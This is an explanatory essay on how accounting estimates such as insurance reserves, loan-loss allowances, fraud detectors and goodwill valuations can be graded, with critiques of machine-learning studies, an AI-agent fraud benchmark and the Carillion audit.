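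The published figures allow a rough test of this objection. In the tests on 2006 to 2008, the managers' absolute error averaged 1.20% of the insurer's assets and their signed error averaged +0.39%. Since the absolute error is over-estimates plus under-estimates and the signed error is over-estimates minus under-estimates, over-estimates contributed (1.20 + 0.39)/2 = 0.795% of assets and under-estimates 0.405%. For a random forest without the managers' input, the averages were 1.10% and +0.14%, which gives 0.62% for over-estimates and 0.48% for under-estimates. The model therefore over-estimated less than the managers did and under-estimated more.

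If an under-estimate costs *k* times as much as an over-estimate of the same size, the total costs are:

managers: 0.795 + 0.405*k*

model: 0.62 + 0.48*k*

The model scores better than the managers until *k* reaches about 2.3, after which the managers score better. Because the published averages are rounded, the true threshold could be anywhere from about 2 to 3. It is plausible that running short is three times as bad as holding too much, so the objection is a serious one.

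The managers' advantage at high values of *k* comes from caution, which anyone can add to a forecast. When underestimates are weighted *k* times as heavily as overestimates, the estimate with the lowest expected penalty is the amount that claims have a probability of *k*/(*k* + 1) of staying below. For *k* = 3, that is the amount with a 75% chance of being enough. A fair test would compare the managers with a model trained to estimate that amount, but Ding and colleagues didn't run one.

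The reporting rules also matter. US insurers have to report "management's best estimate". In the European Union, the best estimate has to equal the "probability-weighted average of future cash flows", as Richman and Balona quote the law in *The Actuary and IBNR Techniques*. Under the European definition, a deliberate margin in the best estimate is an error, however sensible the motive. A supervisor who wants a cushion can demand extra capital, which everyone can see. Outsiders can't see a cushion inside an estimate, and managers can quietly use it up in a bad year.

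Mean absolute error also fits the European definition badly. The median minimises it, and a few very large claims pull the average above the median. For example, a claim with a 90% chance of costing 1 million and a 10% chance of costing 11 million costs 2 million on average. An insurer that reports 2 million for many such claims will miss by 1.8 million on average, while one that reports 1 million will miss by only 1 million but set aside half of what it needs. Mean squared error correctly favours the 2 million estimate (9 against 10). Ding and colleagues also report root mean squared errors, and by that measure the model again did better in 11 of the 15 later tests, so the choice of median or mean does not explain its overall lead.

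Prudence alone does not explain managers' errors either. Insurers with more income to shelter from tax tended to estimate high, which lowers taxable profit. Those that had barely made a profit, or had fallen outside a range that regulators watch, tended to estimate low. Prudence is unlikely to explain that pattern, since an insurer in trouble has the most reason to be careful. These correlations are still far from the proof of manipulation that a regulator needs. All the variables in the analysis together explain just 2% of the variation in managers' errors.

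Ding and colleagues conclude that the same incentives did not affect the model's errors. The evidence for tax is less clear, because the model's errors had a negative association with the tax variable, more than two standard errors from zero, and the researchers tested only for a positive one. The model's estimates may have been too low at the insurers with the largest reserves, which would be a flaw unrelated to anyone's motives.

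### Ten years of good news about reserves

Recent filings suggest that American insurers still overestimate claims overall. NAIC's *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026) shows that the industry as a whole lowered its estimates of earlier years' claims in every year from 2016 to 2025. The 2025 reduction was about $20 billion, or 1.8% of the previous year's surplus (roughly, insurers' capital). Carrier Management (2026) reports a separate calculation by the rating agency AM Best, in which revisions lowered the 2025 loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) by 2.1 percentage points, also about $20 billion.

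If revisions were equally likely to go up or down, and each year were independent, ten reductions in a row would have a 1 in 1,024 chance. The years are not independent, because insurers revise the same claims several times and a favourable trend can last for years. Even so, the run is hard to explain if the estimates included no margin.

The industry's total hides lines of insurance where the estimates were too low. Insurance Insider US's *2024 Schedule P data shows the 'hard market' might not be all that hard* finds that upward revisions got worse in 2024 in commercial car insurance and in "other liability", which includes much of businesses' cover against lawsuits. According to S&P Global, the loss ratio in other liability reached 68.0% in 2025, the highest for 21 years. S&P Global calls comparisons with the early 2000s alarming because insurers in that period had to raise their earlier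 estimates by large amounts. A grader who looked only at the industry's total would give good marks to a company even if its surplus on house fires hid a growing shortfall on lawsuits.

A favourable revision can later be reversed. In 2006 National Lloyds lowered its estimate for 2005 by 3.5 million, which would have counted as favourable in the 2006 figures, but over the next two years it added 3.9 million back. The $20 billion is partly cash that insurers turned out not to owe and partly reductions in estimates that may still change.

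### Warranty provisions

Manufacturers face a smaller version of the insurer's problem. A company that sells a machine with a three-year guarantee has to estimate the repair bills at the time of sale, and they arrive over the next three years. Revisions to these estimates can be large. According to Warranty Week (2024), Ford set aside $1.185 billion in the third quarter of 2023 for warranties on new sales and another $1.134 billion because it had changed earlier estimates. The second amount covers vehicles from several earlier years, so it doesn't mean that Ford had underestimated by half. It also doesn't show whether Ford could have known better, which is how accounting rules distinguish an error from a change of estimate.

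Becker and Schölzel's *Warranty Provisions* (*European Accounting Review*, 2025) uses internal data from a large European manufacturer to compare the company's warranty estimates with those of several machine-learning models. The models were consistently more accurate for individual warranty obligations, and their advantage was larger for the combined estimates of similar products.

Adding up estimates, like averaging them, removes noise and leaves bias. If the company's staff had only been noisier than the models, their accuracy should have improved more than the models' in the totals, but the gap widened instead. Becker and Schölzel report that the models made fewer and less severe overstatements, so much of the human error was a bias towards setting aside too much.

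They then interviewed people about how the company made the estimates, which Ding and colleagues could not do with public filings. They blame two faults in the company's method, aggregation bias and anchoring. Aggregation bias comes from using one average for things that differ. Suppose a company sells equal numbers of pumps, which cost 50 each in repairs, and compressors, which cost 150, so it estimates 100 for every unit. If it then sells 1,500 pumps and 500 compressors, the repairs will cost 150,000 and the estimate will be 200,000. Anchoring is staying too close to a familiar number, in this case historical cost.

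Neither fault requires dishonesty or even carelessness. The interviews suggest that the method survived partly because the company was slow to learn from its misses and partly because auditors preferred a process that stayed the same from year to year. Auditing is easier when this year's calculation can be compared with last year's, even if both are wrong in the same way. Strategic considerations also played a part, so the study does not rule out the prudence objection. The study covers one company, but its explanation is more convincing than any researchers could draw from public filings, because it is based on the method the staff used.

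### Loan losses and the recession of 2020

Banks also estimate loan losses, which are later settled in cash. If a bank has 1,000 loans of 100,000, each with a 2% chance of default, and would lose 40% of any loan that defaults, it expects to lose 800,000 and sets that amount aside as an allowance. At the start of 2020, many large US banks adopted an accounting standard that requires them to recognise the losses they expect over the whole life of a loan, instead of waiting until a loss is probable as they did under the old rules. The allowance therefore depends directly on a forecast of the economy.

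The pandemic arrived within weeks. Banks forecast a wave of defaults and built up their allowances in 2020. The wave didn't come, in part because governments gave households and businesses huge support, and in 2021 the banks released some of the allowances back into profit.

The loan-loss allowances of 2020 were higher than the losses that followed, but this is little evidence of whether they were reasonable. Suppose two banks hold identical loans that will lose 5% of their value in a severe recession and 1% in a mild one. Bank A puts the chance of a severe recession at 40% and sets aside 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6%. Bank B puts it at 10% and sets aside 1.4%. If the recession is mild, both lose 1%, which is less than either set aside.

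Bank B came much closer, but this is only weak evidence that its view was better. Bank A had given the mild recession a 60% chance and Bank B a 90% chance, so what happened was only 1.5 times as likely on B's view as on A's. Someone who had thought the two views equally plausible beforehand should now favour B by 60 to 40.

Having thousands of loans adds little information, because the same economy drives them all. If defaults on any two loans have a correlation of ρ, then *n* loans carry about as much information about the average default rate as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.05, a portfolio of 10,000 loans carries about as much information as 20 independent loans. The insurance study has a milder form of the same problem. It tests its models on 2006, 2007 and 2008, and the 499 insurers in the workers' compensation test for 2006 all depended on the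 same medical costs and much the same labour market.

A grader can still learn something from a single recession by splitting Bank A's allowance into the probability of each scenario and the loss forecast within it. The mild recession happened, so the grader can compare the bank's 1% loss forecast for it with the actual loss, and here the two matched exactly. Judging the 40% probability requires other evidence: how the bank arrived at it, what other forecasters thought at the time, or the bank's record over many recessions, which no bank has under the new rules.

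Comparing banks or loans within the same period also removes part of the shared shock. If a bank expects twice as many defaults among restaurants as among dentists, even one unusual year gives some evidence of whether it ranked them correctly. The European Banking Authority made this kind of comparison using ten years of defaults and got mixed results, but it tested the probabilities that banks use for capital requirements. Accounting probabilities are supposed to move with the economy, so a test must check whether they moved at the right time and by the right amount, which a ten-year average cannot show.

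## Restatements and enforcement cases used as evidence of error

When no later payment shows whether an estimate was reasonable, a grader can look for an official finding that it was wrong. Restatements and enforcement releases are public and dated, and usually describe what the company did. Researchers have used them for years to train and test software that looks for misstated accounts. They are strong evidence about the companies they name but much weaker evidence about other companies.

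### How a company comes to restate

MQ Associates, which ran medical imaging centres in the United States, reported a profit of $1.2 million for 2002. The profit depended on an allowance for the gap between what the centres billed and what they would collect. According to *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), a language-model test built from cases like this one, until late 2004 the company based the allowance on recent cash trends, although it should have analysed how past bills had turned into payments. The allowance was too low. In March 2005 MQ announced that nobody should rely on its accounts for 2002, 2003 and most of 2004, and the 2002 profit became a loss of $3.7 million.

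The company, its auditor or the SEC's staff may find such an error. Management then has to decide whether it is material, meaning large enough to matter to an investor. If the error made the old accounts materially wrong, American rules require the company to warn investors and reissue those accounts. Accountants call this a "Big R" restatement.

A "little r" revision corrects smaller errors that have built up over time. Suppose a company that earns 100 million a year leaves out an expense of 2 million for five years running. Each year's profit is off by only 2%, but charging the missing 10 million to the current year would cut that year's profit by a tenth. The company therefore corrects the prior-year figures shown for comparison in its next report, and it issues no warning. Management makes the first decision about whether an error is material, and it has an obvious reason to prefer a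 revision, which draws less attention.

A database that mixes the two kinds of restatement gives a grader labels that differ greatly in significance. In an early draft of *Using machine learning to detect misstatements*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2020) counted all restatements. They later left out those that companies had not announced in a special filing, because many involved no large event.

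A changed estimate normally leads to neither a restatement nor an enforcement case, as with the warranty provision that fell short because of a defect nobody could have foreseen. MQ's allowance was also an estimate, but the method was faulty, and the company could presumably have applied a better one to its own billing records.

### The SPAC warrants of 2021

A special purpose acquisition company (SPAC) raises money on the stock market before it has a business, then looks for a private company to merge with. Its investors usually receive both shares and warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a fixed price. Most SPACs recorded these warrants as equity. On 12 April 2021, two senior SEC officials, Coates and Munter, published *Statement on Accounting and Reporting Considerations for Warrants Issued by SPACs*, which set out the staff's view that warrants with certain common terms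 were liabilities.

The difference matters because a company has to revalue such a liability every quarter and include the change in its profit or loss. If a SPAC has 10 million warrants and their value rises from $1.00 to $1.50 each, it reports a loss of $5 million. No cash has moved, and the warrants may have risen because investors liked the planned merger.

The SEC staff's view contradicted what Davis Polk's *SEC statement on accounting treatment of SPAC warrants* (2021) calls "widespread practice". According to Kirkland & Ellis' *A SPAC Curveball* (2021), it affected almost every SPAC with warrants, including some that had completed their mergers years before. Each company had to check its own contracts, and Paul, Weiss' *The Impact of the Recent SEC Staff Statement* says the result could be a revision or a restatement. Hundreds of companies restated their financial statements.

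These restatements are very weak evidence of how well any one company's accountants had judged. Because they had one cause, they count as roughly one observation, just as 10,000 loans exposed to the same recession count as far fewer than 10,000 independent observations. They do show that a whole profession can settle on an interpretation that the regulator's staff later reject.

In March 2021, nearly every expert would have classified the warrants as equity. An AI system that did the same would have failed a test based on the later restatements, while one that called them liabilities would have passed. Neither score shows whether the system read the contract carefully. To judge that, a grader would have to check whether it noticed the terms that mattered. RSM's *Accounting for warrants and other instruments issued by SPACs* (2021) explains that the SEC staff's conclusion rested on two common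 features of the warrants, one of which was that the payout could depend on who held the warrant.

A model trained on the 2021 restatements could look very accurate simply by recognising SPACs.

### How much fraud goes undetected

Nobody can count undetected misstatements directly. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how many there are. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies in 2001. When its client Enron collapsed late that year, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion too. They had to find new auditors, who had a strong incentive to look for problems they might otherwise be blamed for, and short sellers and journalists were also looking.

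Dyck and colleagues compared how often frauds that had begun before the collapse came to light among Andersen's former clients and among everyone else's. They assumed that fraud had been equally common in both groups and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's clients. The share of fraud caught in normal times is then

share caught = rate exposed at other firms' clients / rate exposed at Andersen's clients

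If fraud was found at 1% of other auditors' clients and 3% of Andersen's, the true rate was 3% in both groups and ordinary scrutiny caught a third of the fraud.

The estimated share of fraud that is caught depends on what counts as fraud. It was 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors exposed, 0.34 for restatements that went beyond clerical errors, 0.47 for securities fraud in general and 0.52 for SEC enforcement releases. The best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It uses the auditor and restatement measures, for which the comparison has the most statistical power.

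The true share is lower if some of the fraud at Andersen's clients stayed hidden. If the extra scrutiny exposed only 80% of it, 0.33 becomes 0.26. The estimate could instead be too low if Andersen's clients had more fraud than other companies to begin with. Dyck and colleagues found no significant sign of this from 1998 to 2000. Andersen's clients had slightly fewer frauds than the others on three measures, but more restatements (16.4% against 13.7%). If the gap in restatements was real, the estimate based on them would rise from 0.34 to about 0.41, still well under half.

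Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that "fraud" is a loose word for what they measure. The securities cases ended in settlements, so no court established intent, and the restatement measure includes misstatements that nobody calls fraud. They estimate that 41% of large companies misreport in an average year and 10% commit securities fraud. The data cover large companies around the turn of the century, before audit reforms took full effect, so the share caught today may differ.

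Enforcement releases also leave out many cases because the SEC lacks the budget to pursue them all. From 2001 to 2014 it issued an average of 54 releases a year, while shareholders brought 220 class actions.

Even when regulators find a violation, they often find it late. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph*, collected violations by Chinese listed companies from 2003 to 2020 and found that only 30% came to light in the year they happened. This figure doesn't support the one-third estimate, because it counts only violations that regulators eventually found. Wang and colleagues also explain that regulators want to be sure before they accuse a company, so they accept that some fraud will escape. As a result, an accusation is usually right, but the absence of one is weak evidence that a company did not commit fraud.

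### What missing cases do to a detector's score

Suppose 100 of 10,000 annual reports contain misstatements and regulators catch 33. A grader treats the other 9,967 as clean and wants to compare three detectors on precision (the share of flagged reports that are misstated) and recall (the share of misstated reports that are flagged).

| Detector flags | Apparent precision | True precision | Apparent recall | True recall |
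|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 misstated reports | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the 33 caught | 100% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Only the 67 not caught | 0% | 100% | 0% | 67% |

If regulators catch one in three misstatements and only their cases count as errors, a detector that finds every misstatement and flags nothing else appears to raise two false alarms for every real case. This scoring gives full marks to a detector that only reproduces the regulators' cases, and no credit for finding the misstatements they missed.

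Regulators are more likely to pursue large and provable cases, so the 33 are not a random sample of the 100. If they were, every detector's apparent precision would be about a third of its true precision. The grader could correct this by multiplying by three, and the detectors would be ranked correctly even without the correction. But in one test by Bertomeu and colleagues, a model detected 81% of the misstatements behind enforcement releases and only 60% of restatements in general. If the cases that nobody caught are even harder to detect, a score on enforcement cases exaggerates how well a detector would do on the rest.

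The problem barely shows in the AUC, a popular measure. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen misstated report a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gets 0.5. The perfect detector in the table would still have an apparent AUC of 0.997, because the 67 hidden cases are a small fraction of nearly 10,000 reports. This makes the AUC fairly robust to missing cases, but also a poor guide to a detector's accuracy on the short list of reports that an auditor has time to open.

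### Detectors trained on enforcement cases

The best-known attempt to automate the search for accounting fraud shows that a model's short list of suspect companies can change a lot while its AUC stays the same. In 2020 Bao, Ke and colleagues published a model in the *Journal of Accounting Research* that used raw items from company accounts to predict which companies would become the subject of an enforcement release. Their method, RUSBoost, builds many decision trees in sequence, each concentrating on the cases that earlier trees got wrong. It trains them on balanced samples because fraud is rare. Among the 1% of companies it rated riskiest in each year from 2003 to 2008, the model found 16 frauds, against 9 for an older statistical model.

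Frauds often last for years, which makes it hard to test a model fairly. If a company misstated its accounts from 2001 to 2005 and the model trained on the early years as examples of fraud, the model may just recognise the company in 2005. Bao and colleagues said they dealt with this by relabelling the early years as honest whenever the same fraud continued into the test year. But Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, reran their files and found some fraudulent companies in both the training and the test data.

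In *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, Gow (2022) reconstructs how this happened. If a company's data had a gap, for instance in 2004, the researchers' dataset gave the fraud one identifier for 2001 to 2003 and another for 2005. The early years kept their fraud label because they no longer matched the test case. In Gow's example, the SEC did not publish its findings until 2007, so the model was trained on information that was not public in 2005. This is look-ahead bias, as in the insurance study that trained on claims not yet paid.

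Bao and colleagues at first disputed the criticism in *A Response to “Critique of an Article on Machine Learning”* and then published a correction. They had failed to relabel about 10% of the frauds that spanned both periods, "which in turn helped model performance", as *Journal of Accounting Research's Report* (2023) quotes it. Gow compares the results before and after:

| 2003–2008 | Original | Corrected |
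|---|---|---|
| Frauds found by RUSBoost in the top 1% | 16 | 10 |
| Frauds found by the older model in the top 1% | 9 | 8 |
| RUSBoost's ranking score for the top 1% (1 is perfect) | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| RUSBoost's AUC | 0.725 | 0.723 |

On the ranking score, which gives more credit for frauds near the top of the list, RUSBoost had been 75% ahead of the older model and was now 13% behind. A lead of 10 frauds to 8 could easily be luck, and Walker's own count was 8 to 8. The correction emphasised 2003 to 2005, when RUSBoost still led, but Gow pointed out that the original claims covered the whole period to 2008. Gow recommended retracting the paper and publishing a clean version.

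The correction is incomplete. Bao and colleagues left two years between the training and test data because a fraud takes about that long to become public. But their model predicted enforcement releases, and in an early draft of the study the average gap between a fraud and its release was five years. They also ended the test in 2008 because regulators had pursued fewer accounting cases from about 2009, which would have left more frauds unlabelled. A change in the regulator's priorities can therefore make the same detector look worse even when companies behave as before.

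Bertomeu and colleagues added information about audits, governance and the stock market to accounting figures. The accounting figures did not detect misstatements well on their own but became useful in combination with the audit and market data. In the test data, the model flagged 29 misstatements that later led to enforcement releases, all at least a year before the release. If a release typically comes five years after the fraud, a flag one year before the release can still be four years late. The model was much better at recognising misstatements already under way than at predicting their first year, when an auditor would most like to catch them. It had very little ability to predict that first year.

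### Learning from confirmed cases and unknowns

Instead of assuming that every company without a restatement is honest, a researcher can treat its status as unknown. This is called positive-unlabelled learning. It relies on the fact that the full set of reports is a mixture of misstated and honest ones in some proportion, so one can estimate a detector's false alarms without having a single report known to be honest:

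false alarms = all flags − flags on misstated reports

Suppose a detector flags 3% of all reports and 60% of the confirmed misstatements. If 1% of reports are misstated, correct flags make up 0.01 × 60% = 0.6% of reports, so the detector's precision is 0.6/3 = 20%. If regulators catch only a third of misstatements and the true rate is 3%, correct flags make up 1.8% of reports and the precision is 60%. The precision estimate is therefore only as reliable as the assumed rate of misstatement. It also depends on the detector flagging hidden misstatements as often as confirmed ones.

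Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026), in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, try to relax that last assumption. Misstatements that look like honest accounts are less likely to be discovered, so their method gives more weight to cases that are hard for a model to classify. They tested it on 47,086 annual reports by American public companies from 2000 to 2014, about 1% of them misstated. For each test year, they trained the model on the previous three years. If a company restated a training report only after the test year, they removed the label, since nobody would have known about the misstatement at the time. This removed the labels from about 40% of the misstatements in the training data, and from half of the misstatements in the year just before the test.

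The comparison used R-precision. If a year contains 31 misstated reports, R-precision is the share of the model's 31 riskiest-ranked reports that are misstated. The best version of the new method scored 19.95%, against 5.73% for RUSBoost. A neural network that counted all unlabelled reports as honest scored 17.63%, so most of that gap does not come from how the new method treats unlabelled reports. Adding the new method to the same network raised its score to 19.10%. With about 31 misstated reports in an average year, that increase means finding roughly one more misstated report every two years.

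The experiment reproduces the delay in discovering misstatements, which is a real improvement on the tests that let future labels into the training data. But its test labels come from restatements that eventually happened, so a misstatement that nobody ever found is still labeled honest, whatever method the model uses.

### An AI agent that trusted past decisions

In a simulation, the grader can see the hidden cases. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati et al., 2026) simulated a New York food delivery company with 81 million orders and gave AI agents its business records. The simulator determined which couriers stole orders, but the agents could not see this. One task concerned 308 couriers whom the company's risk software had first warned in the second half of the year but never removed. Of these, 78 were thieves, and the agent had to find and remove them.

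The longer version of the instructions told the agent that it could learn what thieves and unlucky couriers looked like from how the software had treated couriers warned in the first half of the year. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took this as true and counted a courier as a thief if the software had removed them or staff had confirmed a theft. It trained several statistical models on those labels and reached an AUC of 0.932 on later data it had held back.

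It then acted against one courier, who was not among the 78, and caught none of the thieves. The simulator's records explain why:

| Couriers warned in the first half | Thieves | Not thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Removed (203) | 199 | 4 |
| Not removed (456) | 254 | 202 |

Of the couriers the software removed, 98% were thieves, but so were more than half of those it left alone. GPT-6 Astra had therefore trained on hundreds of thieves labeled as honest. The AUC was high because it measured how well the models predicted the software's decisions. The task included only couriers the software had not removed, so a model that imitated the software well would clear nearly all 308 of them.

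Given shorter instructions that did not mention the software's past decisions, the same model at the same setting compared delivery records with the buildings where the orders should have gone. It removed 40 of the 78 targets and 25 other couriers who were guilty of something outside the task, but nobody innocent. Across 47 combinations of model and reasoning effort, the average score rose from 8.8 to 32.0 out of 100 with the shorter instructions. Tomitsuka and colleagues caution that the longer version had recommended the bad labels and differed in other ways, so the case does not show that an agent would choose such labels unprompted.

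An accounting firm could easily give an AI system the same bad advice by telling it to learn what sound accounts look like from companies that never restated. Unlike Tomitsuka and colleagues, the firm would have no record of the truth with which to detect the mistake.

### AuditFraudBench

Liu and colleagues built their test for language models entirely from SEC enforcement cases. They collected enforcement releases, used a DeepSeek language model to extract the company, the period and the misconduct, and matched each case with the company's original filing and, where they could find one, the restated version. Human annotators compared the documents to write the reference answers, and the researchers checked samples by hand. The test covers 84 companies and has three tasks.

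In the profit attribution task (34 items), the model is given the reported figures, the restated figures and management's explanation of the results. It has to determine whether the explanation is correct and, if not, what drove the change. In the narrative task (294 items), it gets only a passage from the company's report and has to classify the passage as misleading or not. In the classification task (295 items), it gets a description of the misconduct and has to assign it to one of five patterns, such as recognising revenue too early or manipulating an estimate.

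| | Items | GPT-5.5 | Best of eight models | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit attribution | 34 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading narrative | 294 | 4.1% | 24.5% | 100% |
| Fraud pattern | 295 | 52.2% | 52.2% | 37% |

The last column shows the score of a program that always gives the most common answer. It gets full marks on the first two tasks because every explanation in them is wrong and every passage is misleading. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading too much into the high scores on profit attribution. That task is even easier than they suggest, because the instructions ask whether management's explanation accounts for the change from the reported to the restated figures. Management wrote the explanation before the restatement, so it could hardly account for that change.

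The low scores on misleading passages are just as hard to interpret. The set contains no honest passages, so a model's score is the share of passages it calls misleading. GPT-5.5 called 12 of the 294 passages misleading, and the highest-scoring model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, called 72 misleading. These scores don't show whether Qwen is better at detecting misleading passages or more likely to call any passage misleading.

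The published F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, also aren't comparable between models. GPT-5.5 and a small Qwen model both got 4.1% of the passages right, yet GPT-5.5's F1 score is 0.039 and Qwen's is 0.078. The scores are consistent with the researchers having averaged in a zero for the empty "not misleading" category for the GPT and DeepSeek models but not for Qwen.

Many of the passages do not contain the evidence for the reference answer. One passage, from the 2002 report of the newspaper company Tribune, attributes a 2% rise in revenue to improvements in its main businesses. The reference answer is "misleading" because two of Tribune's newspapers had inflated their circulation figures, which the passage does not mention. A DeepSeek model called the passage straightforward and factual, and a human auditor given only the passage might well have agreed. Another item is a sentence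 about MQ Associates' growth followed by fragments of a table of contents.

Liu and colleagues do identify a real weakness in the models, which checked such passages for false statements but rarely for omissions. GPT-5.5 even treated MQ's admission that it was growing more slowly than its market as a sign of balance.

Models also gave correct answers for irrelevant reasons. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both called a passage from the bank holding company Premier Financial Bancorp misleading because it listed $62 million of total assets and $332 million of loans, which is impossible. The actual fraud involved fictitious loans and hidden losses. If the numbers had been consistent, the models might not have flagged the passage.

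Wording led both models to errors on the classification task. Tribune's inflated circulation involved "fictitious sales", a phrase that also appears in the definition of the revenue category. Both models chose that category, but the annotators had chosen narrative distortion because circulation is not an item of revenue. DeepSeek's smaller model classified every case of narrative distortion as revenue.

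The benchmark also scores explanations by counting how many words they share with the reference. This works badly for classification, where the reference explanations mostly list the legal provisions the company broke. GPT-5.5's explanation correctly traced MQ's restatement to an understated allowance but scored only 0.14 out of 1.

Adding honest passages would make the benchmark much more informative, but choosing them would bring back the problem of missing cases. If Dyck and colleagues are roughly right, a sample of companies that the SEC never pursued would include many that had misstated their accounts, and the benchmark would penalize a model for correctly flagging them.

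Even with perfect labels, enforcement cases would leave out the most common kind of disagreement about estimates, which is between defensible figures. In all 107 cases of manipulated estimates in the classification task, the SEC had already decided that something was wrong. None tests whether a model would accept a cautious or optimistic but defensible allowance, so a model that objected to every allowance would lose no points. If two banks with identical loans set aside 1.4% and 2.6% and no regulator pursues either, neither will appear in the benchmark. Grading those two figures requires examining how the banks arrived at them.

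## Goodwill and other estimates graded by inspecting the reasoning

A grader judging how a company valued its goodwill has little to go on except the reasoning. Goodwill arises when a company buys a business for more than its separate assets are worth, after deducting its debts. A buyer that pays £50 million for a business with net assets of £20 million records the other £30 million as goodwill. It stands for whatever else made the business worth buying, such as loyal customers, and nobody can sell it separately.

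International accounting rules now require a company to test goodwill for impairment each year instead of writing it off in fixed annual amounts. The company compares the book value of the division that contains the goodwill with what the division could earn or be sold for, and writes the goodwill down if the book value is higher. The test usually relies on a discounted cash flow. Suppose a division has a book value of £1,200 million and should produce £80 million of cash next year, growing 2% a year for ever. At a discount rate of 8% it is worth 80/(0.08 − 0.02) = £1,333 million, so the company doesn't write down the goodwill. At 9.5% it is worth £1,067 million and the company has to write off £133 million. A write-down becomes necessary once the rate exceeds 8.67%, which is well inside the range over which competent analysts disagree.

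No later event shows who was right. If the company sells the division three years later, the price reflects interest rates and prospects on the day of the sale. The forecast may have been fair when the company made it, even if the cash falls short. After three years, a grader has seen only the payments that made up 16% of the £1,333 million.

### What an auditor checks

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors in the UK. The 2010 version of its standard on estimates requires the auditor to obtain enough appropriate evidence about whether an estimate is "reasonable", which is a weaker demand than showing that it is right. Management makes the estimate, and the auditor's job is to challenge it.

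Auditors can do so by testing how management got its figure. For the division above, the auditor would redo the arithmetic, compare the £80 million with the budget and past results, and ask what evidence supports the 2% and the 8%. Auditors can also make their own estimate, or a range of reasonable ones, and compare management's figure with it. A third option is to use events between the year-end and the day they sign the audit report, which helps with an unpaid invoice but hardly at all with goodwill.

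International standards also require a look-back, in which the auditor compares earlier estimates with what happened to judge how far to trust this year's estimate. If a company's cash forecasts have been about 10% too high for five years running, this year's forecast probably has the same bias. The look-back isn't meant to prove that last year's accounts were wrong, since a missed forecast is not in itself an error.

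### Ranges far wider than materiality

An auditor's opinion covers only material errors, and a common rule of thumb sets materiality at 5% of pre-tax profit. If the company in the example earns £100 million before tax, materiality is £5 million. A change of about 0.02 percentage points in the discount rate moves the division's value by that much, and nobody knows a discount rate that precisely. The gap between the valuations at 8% and 9.5% is £267 million, or 53 times materiality.

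Real accounts have the same problem. *Extreme Estimation Uncertainty in Fair Value Estimates* (Christensen, Glover and Wood, 2012) examined estimates reported by public companies and found that the uncertainty in those based on management's own models was many times greater than materiality. Changes in such estimates often affect profit, so profit is uncertain too.

A wide range also makes the auditor's test easier to pass. When a company's figure lies outside the auditor's range, the minimum error is the distance to the nearest end. Suppose the company reports 100 and the auditor's range centres on 80. The company has to correct at least 15 if the range is 75 to 85, at least 5 if it is 65 to 95, and nothing if it is 55 to 105. The company therefore has to change less when the auditor is less certain. *The Effects of Uncertainty and Disclosure on Auditors' Fair Value Materiality Decisions*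 provides evidence that auditors measure from the nearest end. In the dissertation behind that article, Griffin (2010) found that imprecision sometimes made auditors more likely to demand an adjustment, but the adjustment was smaller.

### Carillion

Carillion built hospitals and roads and ran services for the British government. KPMG, its auditor for 19 years, gave its 2016 accounts a clean opinion on 1 March 2017. In July and September that year, the company announced provisions of £1.045 billion, mainly for losses on contracts, and wrote £134 million off its goodwill, according to the FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG LLP, KPMG Audit plc and two former partners* (2023). It went into liquidation in January 2018 with nearly £7 billion of liabilities and £29 million in cash, according to the House of Commons report *Carillion* (2018).

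Goodwill made up £1,571 million of the £2,163 million of long-term assets on Carillion's last year-end balance sheet, according to an article in The Accountant. KPMG's audit partner, Peter Meehan, told the House of Commons inquiry that Carillion had not written down any of the goodwill in his three years on the audit. In its paper for the February 2017 audit committee, KPMG called management's forecast "very optimistic". The forecast left out payments to the pension deficit and assumed that a cash benefit from the construction business would last forever. KPMG reduced the forecast and still found a value £840 million above book value.

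The collapse is weaker evidence that the goodwill was overstated than it seems. About £1.2 billion of it belonged to the UK services business, which Meehan said was not part of the July write-down, and a profitable division can lose its value because its parent runs out of cash. Even in the autumn of 2017, Carillion had written off less than 9% of its goodwill. The regulator, the FRC, found in its *Summary of Findings in Decision 1* that KPMG had not obtained enough support for important assumptions behind the cash flow forecasts. The summary doesn't give a figure for what the goodwill was worth.

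The evidence about Carillion's construction contracts is much stronger. A builder books profit as the work proceeds, so the profit depends on a forecast of the final cost. If a contract pays £100 million and the builder expects to spend £97 million, it books a profit of £1.5 million by the halfway point. If it expects to spend £103 million, it has to book the whole £3 million loss at once. Raising the forecast cost by about 6% therefore turns a £1.5 million profit into a £3 million loss.

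Meehan told the MPs that there is "no right answer" on such contracts, only a wide acceptable range. He said Carillion's former chief executive thought a customer in Qatar owed the company about £200 million, while the customer thought Carillion owed it about as much. He attributed the July losses largely to later events, such as the blockade of Qatar and bad weather on a road project in Aberdeen, and to management's decision to be more cautious.

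Carillion's own staff had expected large losses well before July. The Financial Conduct Authority, which polices UK markets, compares their forecasts with the ones Carillion used in its budgets. These are the figures in FCA's *Final Notice* (2026), in millions of pounds:

| Project | Staff forecast | Budget forecast | Gap | Gap in April 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Liverpool hospital | −21 | +13.6 | 35 | 72 |
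| Battersea Power Station | −25 | +10 | 35 | 43 |
| Aberdeen road | −78 | −10 | 68 | 85 |
| Midland Metropolitan hospital | −15.7 | +17.7 | 33 | 33 |

The forecasts date from December 2016, except those for the Midland hospital, which date from April 2017. By April the gaps totalled about £233 million, and in July Carillion set aside £240 million for the same four projects. So the Aberdeen loss, at least, was mostly visible inside the company before KPMG signed.

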